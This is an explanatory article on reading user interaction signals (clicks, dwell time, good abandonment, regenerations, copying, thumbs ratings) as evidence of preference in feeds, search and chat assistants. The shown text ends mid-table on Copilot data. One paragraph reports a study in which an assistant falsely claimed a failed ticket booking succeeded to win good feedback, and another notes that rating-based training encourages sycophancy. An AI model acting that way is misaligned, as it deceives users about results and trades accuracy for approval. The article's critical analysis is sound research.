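# Clicks, edits and thumbs ratings as evidence of what users want from AI systems

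## What interaction signals are and what they are asked to show

An interaction signal is a recorded user action, or the absence of one, that a system treats as evidence of what the user prefers. Recommender systems, which choose and order posts, videos or products for each user, collect clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT collect thumbs ratings, requests for a new answer, edits to the assistant's text and when the user leaves. Companies use these records to rank content, compare versions of a product and train models. The two usual classes of signal are implicit feedback, which is inferred from behaviour that had another purpose, such as a click or an edit, and explicit feedback, which is an evaluation the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs rating or a survey answer.

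Take an invented user, Ana, whose social media feed stores these lines one evening.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | A friend's holiday photograph: on screen for 2 seconds |
| 20:14:07 | A stranger's post about a rail strike: opened, on screen for 48 seconds, one reply |
| 20:14:55 | A cookery video: automatic start, played to the end |
| 20:16:20 | A long article on pensions: on screen for 1 second, no click |
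| 20:16:21 | App closed |

These entries are typical of the signals that platforms use. In the code for its For You feed, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts for every post, including likes, replies, clicks, dwell (time spent on the post), blocks and reports. But each entry in Ana's log has several possible explanations. Two seconds may have been enough to take in the photograph. She may have replied out of interest or anger. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people sometimes reply to items that anger them and click on items only to find out what they are. The video may have played while nobody was in the kitchen. Ana may have rejected the pensions article or never looked at it.

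The next morning she asks a chat assistant for help.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:30:00 | Request for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler |
| 08:30:12 | First answer complete, 350 words |
| 08:30:40 | Click on "regenerate" |
| 08:30:52 | Second answer complete, 340 words |
| 08:31:30 | New message asking for half the length |
| 08:31:38 | Third answer complete, 170 words |
| 08:32:10 | Text copied, window closed, no rating |

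The request for half the length seems to be the clearest evidence in either log. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting an assistant to a user from past conversations, formalizes the underlying assumption that when a message carries feedback, the next answer has a higher expected value to the user than the previous one. This holds only on average, because the assistant may misread the message, the user may be moving on to the next part of the task, or her goals may have changed. The regeneration is harder to interpret, since she may have disliked the first letter or just wanted a second one to compare. Copying suggests acceptance, but she may rewrite the whole letter in her email program, where the log doesn't record her changes.

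### Four things that "preference" can mean

The log shows that Ana replied to the post about the strike. She presumably wanted to answer the stranger at that moment. If asked the next day, she might say she would rather not see such posts in her feed. Whether the quarrel was good for her is a separate question, which depends on things like her sleep, her mood and whether she learned anything.

Here, a preference is what a user would choose between the options at hand. It can differ between the moment of use (momentary preference) and later reflection (reflective preference). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes an idealised version of the reflective kind, in which a person's "ideally considered" preferences are those she would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. It adds that there is no easy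 way to find out what these are. A survey the morning after gets closer to them than a click does, but the person answering is still busy and has only partial information. The difference between momentary and reflective preferences matters in practice because many users complain about the heated tone of online debate but still engage with outrage, as noted in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024).

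Welfare is how well the user's life goes as a result, whether or not she notices or reports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts that define welfare by material conditions, by the satisfaction of a person's wishes, and by mental states such as happiness. If the wish-based account excludes misinformed and self-defeating wishes, welfare is close to reflective preference. On the other accounts, the two can differ widely. People also choose things for reasons unrelated to their own good. Someone who reads about a famine out of a sense of duty gets what she prefers but may be no better off.

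A recommendation can also suit a person's tastes but turn out badly because of the effort it takes to follow. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a diner who follows a recommendation to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and wishes she had gone to a nearby café. The visit still counts as a success in the restaurant's data, but the paper defines the benefit to her as the value of the experience minus the burden of getting there.

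Designers cannot observe welfare or reflective preference directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The most common proxy is engagement, the amount of use a system gets, counted in clicks, time, messages or return visits. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), written partly by practitioners at large recommender companies, defines engagement as behavioural data thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or others.

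### The case for behaviour, and what it assumes

The classic argument for inferring preferences from behaviour comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and leaving mental states out of the theory. In the simplest version of this idea, revealed preference, a person shows that X is at least as good for her as Y when she picks X from a set of options that also contains Y. A consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, makes the theory testable. It requires that if she picks X when Y is available, she never picks Y and not X from another set containing both. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in leaving out mental states, but they kept the method of inferring an ordering from choices.

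Interaction signals are practical for a company with millions of users because it can collect them from everyone who uses the product, at almost no cost, without asking anyone to describe her own tastes. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. They found 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 cases in which the user repeated a request and 4,773 in which she rephrased it. Fixed rules picked out the repeats and rephrasings and a language model checked them, so those counts are already interpretations. Even so, a developer who looked only at the button would have had very little evidence of dissatisfaction.

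People are also poor at describing what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), predictions using the weights users said they gave each factor did worse than both naive baselines and predictions based on behaviour. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the recommender industry has largely dropped systems that use people's ratings of content, because the ratings were worse at predicting what users did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because judging signals by how well they predict behaviour favours behavioural signals. A rating that recorded a user's considered view could fail this test because she does not always act on that view. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) avoids some of this circularity by predicting which answer users themselves marked as better. In its predictive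 model, mouse and eye behaviour carried much more weight than the length of the answer, which is often the most important feature in standard reward models.

Inferring "she prefers X" from "she chose X" requires several assumptions, including that she saw the alternatives. Revealed preference is defined relative to a set of options, but a log often omits that set or includes items she never noticed. On a feed, the ranking system selects the set, which can also change what a choice means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her tastes are the same in both cases, yet her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

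A choice is evidence of what a person wants only if she understood the options. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) discusses workers who put all their retirement savings into their own employer's shares. Surveys find that workers on average think such shares are less risky than a diversified fund, so the choice reflects a mistake about risk as well as what the worker wants for her old age. A log of choices does not separate such beliefs from desires.

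The choice must also be free and active. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after they were hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Changing the default is very unlikely to have changed what people wanted for their retirement by that much. A video that starts by itself is also a default, which is a reason to discount Ana's cookery clip as evidence of what she wants.

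Finally, the user must be able to judge the result. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which an assistant tries to book a ticket for a user simulated by another language model. The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the failure. The assistant tended to get negative feedback when it admitted the error, but could immediately get a good rating when it falsely reported success.

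How well these conditions hold depends on the decision. Beshears and colleagues accept a child's choice of chocolate over vanilla ice cream as evidence of what the child prefers, since the flavours are familiar and the result is immediate. Choosing between two email subject lines is similar. Acting on an assistant's advice about a pension is much closer to the savings plan, because the user may not learn for decades whether the advice was sound.

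All of these also assume that the system observes the preference without producing it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that when a recommender keeps retraining on its users, its predictions may improve because it has learned about them, because they have changed on their own, or because it has led them to behave in ways that raise its score.

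### Why thumbs ratings belong with clicks

Thumbs ratings are explicit feedback, which Hong and colleagues regard as reliable but scarce because a rating does almost nothing to help the user finish her task. But if rating brings so little benefit, those who do it will tend to be people with strong feelings or a habit of rating, and they may not resemble the users who don't rate. Raters also judge within seconds, knowing only what is on the screen. Thumbs ratings therefore have the same gaps as logged behaviour and many of the same biases, so they belong in the same analysis as clicks and edits.

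### A simple measurement model

It helps to write down what has to happen before an action enters the log. For a click,

P(click) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × σ(v + h − c)

Here v is the value the user expects from the item, h is the strength of habit, c is the effort of acting, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The first factor describes exposure, meaning whether, where and how prominently the system showed the item. Propensity is the probability that a user saw an item or left feedback. Analysts can use it to correct for effects such as the extra clicks that items get at the top of a list.

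Suppose clicking takes effort c = 2 and habit plays no part. A site shows article A to 90 of its 100 users, and the 72 who notice it expect a value of v = 1. About 27% of those 72 click, giving 19 clicks. The site shows article B to 50 users, and the 20 who notice it expect v = 2. Half of those 20 click, giving 10 clicks. Article A gets almost twice as many clicks, although users who notice the articles expect more from B. Missing clicks are even more misleading, because only 10 of the 90 users who did not click on B noticed it and passed it over. A system that treats every missing click as a rejection would be wrong about the other 80.

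The same form fits a thumbs rating, where v is what the user gains by giving the rating. That gain is usually close to nothing, so whether a rating appears depends mostly on effort and habit. A single count cannot separate the terms, because few clicks may mean low value, high effort or poor placement.

Milli and colleagues take a related approach, treating value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and inferring it from several observed behaviours. They fitted such a model to data from millions of Twitter users, assuming that users do not value posts on which they click "See less often". In the fitted model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. This ordering is plausible, but the model's definition of "value" comes from the single assumption about the "See less often" button.

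Even a perfect correction for exposure, effort and habit recovers only v, the value the user expects at the moment of action. Inferring reflective preference or welfare also requires evidence from outside the log, or a model of how they differ from v. For example, *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) assigns each item separate "enrichment" and "temptation" values.

### How signals act on a system

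Signals affect what a recommender shows through the ranking score, the number by which a feed or search engine orders items. According to X's description of its own feed, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, then removes duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A model then uses the user's past actions to predict how likely she is to like, reply to, share, hide or report each remaining post. As heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The posts with the highest totals go to the top, subject to adjustments such as one that stops a single author from filling the feed.

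The weights reflect much of the judgement about what each action is worth. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists the weights in X's first code release, in 2023, as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. A 2% chance of a reply then added 0.27 to a post's score, more than five times as much as a 10% chance of a like. In August 2026 X published new weights that set a reply at 5.0, so the same 2% chance adds only 0.10.

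Developers usually train chat assistants on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a language model that has learned to continue text. Paid annotators compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good a response is. In the standard set-up, the probability that annotators prefer the first answer is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function and r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. During reinforcement learning, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

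Users' own feedback can replace annotators' judgments. Williams and colleagues note that, for developers, this feedback is free, arrives continuously, fits the commercial interest in satisfied users, and could let an assistant adapt to each person. But a thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so the paired method does not apply directly. Developers can instead use a technique such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains the assistant on separate good and bad examples, or build a reward model that predicts the feedback itself. Hong and colleagues built such a reward model to grade assistants. On a test set with equal numbers of well and badly received answers, it agreed with users' signals 77.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

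Either method makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds of answers users approved of, whatever their reasons. If users give a thumbs-up more often to answers that agree with them, training on their ratings encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes the assistant's answers less accurate or its advice worse.

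## Reading clicks, dwell time and abandonment in search and feeds

Researchers have studied clicks, reading time and departures without a click mostly on search engines. Search is easier to study than a feed because the user has typed what she is looking for, and independent judges can say which results fit the query. Much of the evidence dates from 2005 to 2014, when a results page was typically a list of ten links. The percentages describe that period, but the same problems of interpretation apply to newer pages and to feeds.

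### What a click supports

A click records that the user opened an item after seeing its title, picture or a short extract. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched to find out how well clicks indicate relevance (*Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, 2005). The group's longer account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), describes two rounds of the experiment. In the first, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. Half the questions required finding a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and half required finding a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The eye-tracker produced usable recordings for 29 students. Separate judges saw the same results in random order and ranked them by how promising their extracts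 looked.

On average, the students read from the top down. They looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google's first result may have been better, or the students may have trusted Google to put the best result first.

The second round, with 22 new students and usable recordings for 16 of them, distinguished between these explanations. A server between the students and Google set the order of the results. Some students saw Google's normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole list reversed. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything. The table counts the results pages on which a student clicked on only one of the top two links.

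| Order shown | Better extract, according to the judges | Clicked only the first link | Clicked only the second link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The first link got more clicks even when the second was better, 15 against 9 across the two conditions. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias. If position had made no difference, each link would have won equally clearly when it was the better one. The counts are small, but the effect is statistically significant in both conditions.

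Relevance also affected which results the students clicked. When the list was in reverse order, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, so they were searching further for something relevant. But the results they clicked were less relevant than before. The judges gave the clicked extracts an average rank of 2.10 in the normal condition and 2.45 in the reversed one, where 1 is the best. A mediocre result can therefore get more clicks among bad results than among good ones, so a click rate doesn't measure relevance on a fixed scale.

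A click is evidence that the user judged a result better than the ones she passed over. Suppose she clicks on results 1, 3 and 5 in a list of seven. Since people mostly read downwards, she probably saw result 2 and decided against it before clicking on result 3. Her clicks are therefore evidence that she judged 3 better than 2, and 5 better than both 2 and 4. They are not evidence about results 6 and 7, which she may never have seen. The eye-tracking data support this reasoning. Before clicking on the third result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time but at the fourth only 48% of the time.

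In the first round, 80.8% of the comparisons produced by this rule agreed with the judges, fairly close to the 89.5% agreement between one judge and another. In the second round, agreement with the judges was 88.0% for the normal order, 79.6% for the swapped order and 83.0% for the reversed order. These differences were not significant, even though changing the order distorted the clicks themselves.

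A similar rule, which treats a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it, did even better in the first round, at 84.1%. But much of that accuracy came from Google having already ranked the more relevant results higher. The rule would have scored 62.4% even for a user who always clicked the first link without reading. With the list reversed, its accuracy was 70.0%. Anyone checking a rule for interpreting clicks should therefore test it on reordered results, because a rule that merely repeats the existing ranking will look accurate on the original order.

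The "skipped above" rule produces no comparisons from a click on the top result, and every comparison it does produce favours a lower item over a higher one. A ranking model trained only on these comparisons could fit them all by reversing the list. Engineers also need other methods, such as inverse propensity weighting, which corrects for each item's chance of being seen.

The rule also assumes that users have to click on an item to benefit from it. This is usually true of web links but often false on a feed. Suppose Ana scrolls past a friend's holiday photograph and then opens a post about a rail strike. Applied mechanically, the rule implies that she preferred the post, although she could have enjoyed the photograph without opening it. Comparisons on a feed are safer between items of the same kind, such as two article links that both need a click.

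### Clickbait and the value of what lies behind the link

The user decides whether to click before she has read the page, so a good headline can raise v, her expected value in the measurement model, without improving the article. Clickbait is the extreme case, where the headline or picture leads her to expect much more than the page provides.

Joachims and colleagues measured a mild form of this gap by asking judges to assess the pages as well as the extracts. In the second round, the "skipped above" rule agreed with judgements of the extracts 83.1% of the time and with judgements of the pages 78.2% of the time. The drop was probably modest partly because Google took each extract from the page itself. On a feed, the publisher usually writes the headline and chooses the picture, and earns money or attention from each click, so the gap between promise and content is likely to be wider.

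In an invented example, a site shows each of two headlines to 1,000 people. "What your boiler is hiding from you" gets 120 clicks, but 90 of those readers leave within five seconds. "How to raise the pressure in your boiler" gets 60 clicks, and 10 readers leave within five seconds. The first headline gets twice as many clicks, but only 30 of its readers stay past five seconds, compared with 50 for the second. A system that ranks by clicks will show the first headline to more people, and publishers who watch their traffic will write more headlines like it.

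Clickbait therefore shows up after the click, above all in quick returns to the list. A second click on the same list is another possible sign. The Cornell researchers tested whether a later click marks a better result than an earlier one. This was true 46.9% of the time when results were judged by their extracts, which is no better than chance, and 64.3% of the time when they were judged by the pages themselves. The researchers suggest that a misleadingly promising extract drew the first click and the student then came back and chose again. The margins of error are around 15 percentage points, so the result is only suggestive.

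### Dwell time

Dwell time is how long a user spends on an item after opening it or, in a feed, how long the item stays on the screen. Engineers often use it to filter out accidental clicks and clickbait. The best-known filter counts a click as satisfied if the user stays for at least 30 seconds. It goes back to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), in which Fox, Karnawat and colleagues collected satisfaction ratings through a browser add-on while people searched. They found a strong correlation between those ratings and behaviour that included clicks, dwell time and how the session ended.

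Other early studies disagreed about reading time on its own. According to Joachims and colleagues, two studies from the 1990s found that it indicated interest in news stories. Kelly and Belkin (2004) found that it did not indicate relevance in search tasks because it varied so much between people and tasks. These findings may be compatible, since someone browsing the news can stop when she gets bored, but someone with a question to answer may have to work through a page she dislikes.

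*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples that the 30-second rule misclassifies. A person who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page that judges considered unsatisfying. Another, who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm, spent 19 seconds on an easy page that judges considered satisfying.

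To see how the right threshold varies, the researchers took 104,000 clicks from the logs of a large commercial search engine in March 2013. They had no ratings for these clicks, so as a rough label they counted a click as dissatisfied if the user reworded her query next, and as satisfied otherwise. They grouped the clicks by topic, type of query and reading difficulty. For each group they fitted one curve to the dwell times of satisfied clicks and another to those of dissatisfied clicks, then looked for the dwell time beyond which the satisfied curve was higher.

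| Type of page | Dwell time beyond which satisfaction was more likely |
|---|---|
| Easy to read | About 160 seconds |
| Moderately difficult | About 175 seconds |
| Difficult | More than 200 seconds |
| Technical help on computer companies' pages | About 210 seconds |

The threshold was much shorter for shopping pages than for technical help. On moderately difficult pages, the typical dwell time for a dissatisfied click was about 30 seconds, the point at which the common rule starts to count a click as successful. On difficult pages, it was more than 50 seconds.

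It would be a mistake to replace 30 seconds with 160, however, because the researchers had balanced their data so that half of the clicks were satisfied. Real logs are not like that. In a separate sample that human judges rated, 82.8% of clicks were satisfied. The share of satisfied clicks matters because

odds of satisfaction at time t = [f_S(t) / f_D(t)] × [P(S) / P(D)]

where f_S and f_D are the heights of the satisfied and dissatisfied curves at time t, and P(S) and P(D) are the overall shares of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. At 160 seconds on an easy page the two curves are equally high, so the first ratio is 1. In the balanced data the second ratio is also 1, which makes the chance of satisfaction 50%. If 82.8% of all clicks are satisfied, the second ratio is 0.828/0.172, or about 4.8, and the chance at 160 seconds is 82.8%. Satisfaction then remains the better guess at much shorter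 times, until the dissatisfied curve is almost five times as high as the satisfied one. This calculation is rough, since it mixes labels from judges with labels based on reworded queries. But it shows why a threshold from one dataset can fail on another, even when the pages and readers are similar. The differences between types of page are the more useful finding.

Page length also affects dwell time. At 240 words a minute, a reader finishes a 60-word notice in 15 seconds and a 1,200-word article in five minutes. A 30-second rule therefore counts the notice as a failure even if the reader finishes it, but counts the article as a success if the reader gives up after a tenth of it. A ranking system that learns from such labels will come to favour long and difficult pages. One sign of this is a rise in average dwell time without a fall in the number of reworded queries. Video feeds have a related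 problem called video-length bias.

Dwell time measurements can also mislead. Kim and colleagues measured dwell time as the gap between a click and the next click or query that the search engine recorded. That gap includes the time the page takes to load, any time spent on pages the user visits from there, and interruptions such as a phone call. If the user never returns to the search engine, the gap has no endpoint. Software on the user's device may record more of what they were doing, and *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) points out that estimates depend on what information is available about the search. Two companies that report "time on page" may therefore be measuring different things.

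Even when measured accurately, a long dwell time can mean at least three things. The user may be interested. She may be confused, as when someone reads a page about tax allowances for four minutes and still doesn't know which one applies to her. Or inertia may keep her there, as when the next video starts and stopping it takes more effort than letting it run.

Other entries in the log can help to tell these apart. A reworded query after a long visit points to confusion. Saving the page, or searching for more by the same author, points to interest. Inertia, as with Ana's cookery video, is harder to spot because it leaves few other entries in the log. A platform could check for it by turning off automatic play for a random group of users. If viewing of cookery videos falls by half in that group, much of the earlier viewing was not a deliberate choice.

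Short dwell times are just as ambiguous, since a user who wants a shop's opening hours needs only a few seconds to find them. A short dwell time is better evidence of disappointment when the item is long and the user immediately opens another on the same subject.

### When no click is a good result

Search companies traditionally treated abandonment, in which the user leaves a results page without clicking, as a sign of failure. It is strong evidence against the results when the user then tries another query. In the second round of the Cornell experiment, about 40% of queries drew no click. When a student reworded such a query and then clicked on a result, Joachims and colleagues assumed that this result was better than the top two she had ignored. This assumption agreed with the judges' ratings 84.5% of the time, more often than the "skipped above" rule did.

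A user who neither clicks nor searches again may already have her answer. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for an abandoned query that the results page itself answered. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the page and leave, but someone who types "free ringtones" presumably wants to download one, which the results page cannot provide.

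The researchers, who worked at Google, sampled queries from its logs in the autumn of 2008, choosing those with no click and no further query within 24 hours. They could not ask the users what they had wanted, so they read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it.

| Country | Abandoned mobile queries that a results page could answer | Abandoned PC queries that a results page could answer |
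|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits on good abandonment, and they include queries marked "maybe". The researchers then checked the pages Google returned, which on average clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable mobile queries and 56% of the answerable PC queries. Neither step measured whether a particular user was satisfied. Someone could have given up in frustration even though the page showed the weather forecast she wanted. But the figures are high enough to rule out treating every abandoned query as a failure. Li and colleagues suggest that the mobile rates were higher because phones of the time opened web pages slowly and people used them for quick questions, such as what time a film started.

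Counting every search without a click as a failure, or every one as a success, leads to bad decisions. If a company counts them as failures, adding an exchange-rate box will seem to make its search engine worse, since people no longer need to visit a currency site. Counting them as successes will make results so poor that people give up seem excellent. The type of answer may matter too. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) uses the logs of a commercial search engine to study how different types of answers, such as weather, flights and currency, affect mobile users' behaviour and satisfaction.

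AI summaries have extended this from exchange rates to almost any question. Google began placing its AI Overviews at the top of many results pages in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced such a summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that, across nearly 69,000 searches, users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without. Users ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

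In this data, 85% of searches without a summary led to no click on an ordinary result, compared with 92% of searches with one. A system that treated the lack of a click as rejection would have counted most searches as failures, with or without a summary.

The summaries probably caused some of the gap in clicks, because a summary can replace a visit to a website, but the comparison does not show how much. Google decides which searches get a summary, and it may choose questions that people would have settled from the extracts anyway. Measuring the effect would require showing or hiding the summary at random for the same kinds of query.

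The data also do not show that people who left had got what they needed. An exchange rate is a single number from a known source, but a summary of how to treat a child's fever may be wrong in ways that a parent cannot see. If she believes it and closes the page, the log looks the same as it would after a correct answer. Good abandonment originally required only that the answer be on the page. With a written summary, someone must also check that the answer is right, and the user's behaviour at that moment cannot show whether it is.

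Fewer clicks also leave less evidence about the pages below the summary. At 8 clicks per 100 searches instead of 15, a search engine collects about half as many comparisons between results. The remaining clicks probably come from an unusual group, such as users who distrust the summary or want more detail. A page that supplied the summary's facts may get no visits, so a ranking system that relies on clicks would not count it as useful.

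### Separating preference from confidence

A recommender has to work with unclear signals, and for most pairs of user and item it has no signal at all. Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky proposed an influential way to handle this in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). Their method splits each entry in the log into a guess about what the user prefers and a measure of how much to trust that guess.

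Let r be the amount of interaction between a user and an item, for example the number of times she watched a programme, with half a viewing counted as 0.5. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 if there was no interaction. The confidence is

c = 1 + αr

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. With α = 40, a user's log might give these values.

| Programme | r | Preference p | Confidence c |
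|---|---|---|---|
| Watched three times | 3 | 1 | 121 |
| Half watched | 0.5 | 1 | 21 |
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model gives each user and each programme a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists together to get a predicted preference, s. Training adjusts the numbers to minimise the sum of c(p − s)² over all pairs, plus a penalty on extreme values. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for every programme. The one she watched three times adds 121 × 0.4² = 19.36 to the sum, while one she never watched adds 1 × 0.6² = 0.36. Training therefore puts much more weight on raising the first prediction than on lowering the second.

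The unwatched programmes still matter because there are so many of them. One full viewing, with a confidence of 41, counts for as much as 41 unwatched programmes with a confidence of 1 each. If the model had to give all 42 programmes the same score, the best score would be the weighted average, 41/82 = 0.5. Leaving out the unwatched programmes would not work, because every remaining preference would be 1 and the model could fit the data perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything.

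The model sensibly treats the absence of a click as weak evidence of dislike, since the catalogue has thousands of programmes and the user has never heard of most of them. It handles positive evidence less well, because any interaction sets p to 1 and further interaction can only raise the confidence that the user likes the item. If a viewer turns off a film in disgust halfway through, the model records a preference of 1 with a confidence of 21. A series that played automatically while the viewer slept gets a higher confidence than a short film she chose and loved.

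Designers can reduce these errors by changing what goes into r. They could leave out viewing that started automatically, or count a click only when the user stayed long enough for that type of page. They could also give a zero more confidence when they know she saw the item and passed it over, as with the skipped results in the eye-tracking study. To do this, they need to record what appeared on her screen as well as what she clicked.

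## Reading regenerations, edits and thumbs ratings in chat assistants

A chat assistant usually gives one answer at a time, so there are no skipped results to compare it with. When a user asks for another answer, edits the text or clicks a thumbs button, the analyst has to work out what the user was comparing the answer with. It may have been an earlier answer, or only the answer the user had in mind.

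### Regenerations

A regeneration records that the user asked for another answer to the same message. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), which uses data from the Chai chatbot platform, defines a "retry rate" as the share of answers that users regenerate at least once. Users regenerate for several reasons, so this rate is an imperfect measure of failure. In *Is 'regenerate response' a clean slate*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person describes regenerating bad answers and often getting better ones. In another thread, *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a user describes producing several versions of every answer to choose among them. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) likewise presents ChatGPT's button as a way to see more options. Other users may click because the answer stopped halfway or never appeared.

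Technical faults are the easiest explanation to check, since the server usually records errors and incomplete answers. Rejection and curiosity are harder to tell apart, though timing helps a little. Ana clicked "regenerate" 28 seconds after the first version of her letter to the landlord was complete. At 240 words a minute, she could have read 112 of its 350 words in that time, plus whatever she read as the text was appearing. She may have disliked the opening, but she probably did not evaluate the whole letter. Scrolling and mouse movements can show more about what a user read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* describes an experiment in which 59 paid workers asked 1,336 questions. Adding mouse and webcam gaze data raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 55% to 64%. The most direct check is to ask a small random sample of users why they clicked, with one-tap options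 such as "wrong", "wanted another version" and "did not load".

If the user then keeps the second answer, a developer might record that she preferred it to the first and train on the pair. Whether the record is accurate depends on why she regenerated. Assume that each answer has a 60% chance of being good enough, independently of the others, and that users always continue from the latest answer. If users regenerate only after a bad answer, the second is better than the first 60% of the time and equally bad the other 40%. If they regenerate out of curiosity, regardless of the first answer's quality, the second is better 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), worse 24% of the time and no different the remaining 52%. The log looks the same in both cases, but when users regenerate out of curiosity, the recorded preference is wrong as often as it is right.

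Keeping the second answer is better evidence that a user prefers it when they could easily have gone back to the first. The forum user who collected versions was complaining that, after a change to ChatGPT, regenerating an answer made the earlier one disappear for good. Users of that interface may carry on from the second answer only because they can't return to the first. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns that even small interface changes can noticeably alter the amount and type of implicit feedback, so an analyst needs to know which version each user saw.

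Regeneration gives the best evidence when a user looks at the second answer, returns to the first, and then copies one of them. Her choice is evidence that she preferred that answer to the other, though she may have found both poor. Ana's log is much weaker evidence of a preference. Her two letters were 350 and 340 words long, and her next message asked for half the length, so her complaint applies to both.

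### Copying, accepting and sending unchanged

A user who copies text may intend to use it, but she may also want to check it, show it to a colleague or paste it into a rival assistant. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) compares what happened to AI text in logs of people writing and programming. Of 238 passages of code that programmers copied from a chat, none survived intact in the final program. The programmers discarded 81.1% altogether, so counting each copy as a success would have been badly misleading.

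Writers, by contrast, deleted only 7.2% of the characters that the AI had inserted, compared with 9.6% of those they had typed themselves. One possible reason is that faults in a paragraph are harder to notice than faults in code, which often fails when it runs. The paper presents this explanation cautiously because its writers and programmers also differed in their tasks, the length of the suggestions and how the software recorded their actions. The writers may also have kept short suggestions because they had judged them suitable.

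Sending a text unchanged is stronger evidence of use than copying it, but it is not evidence that the text is correct. If the letter to Ana's landlord cites a law that doesn't exist, she will send it unchanged because she doesn't know that. Someone with the relevant knowledge has to check a sample of unedited texts to find out whether they are good.

Researchers have studied acceptance most closely in code completion, where the software suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and she presses a key to accept. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub, which makes the Copilot completion tool, studied whether acceptance correlates with how productive people feel. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying out Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to usage records. Respondents rated twelve statements,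 such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for perceived productivity.

| Measure | Average across users | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown that the user accepted | 26% | 0.24 |
| Accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | 64% | 0.06 |
| Accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | 46% | 0.00 |
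| Accepted suggestions mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 76% | 0.04 |

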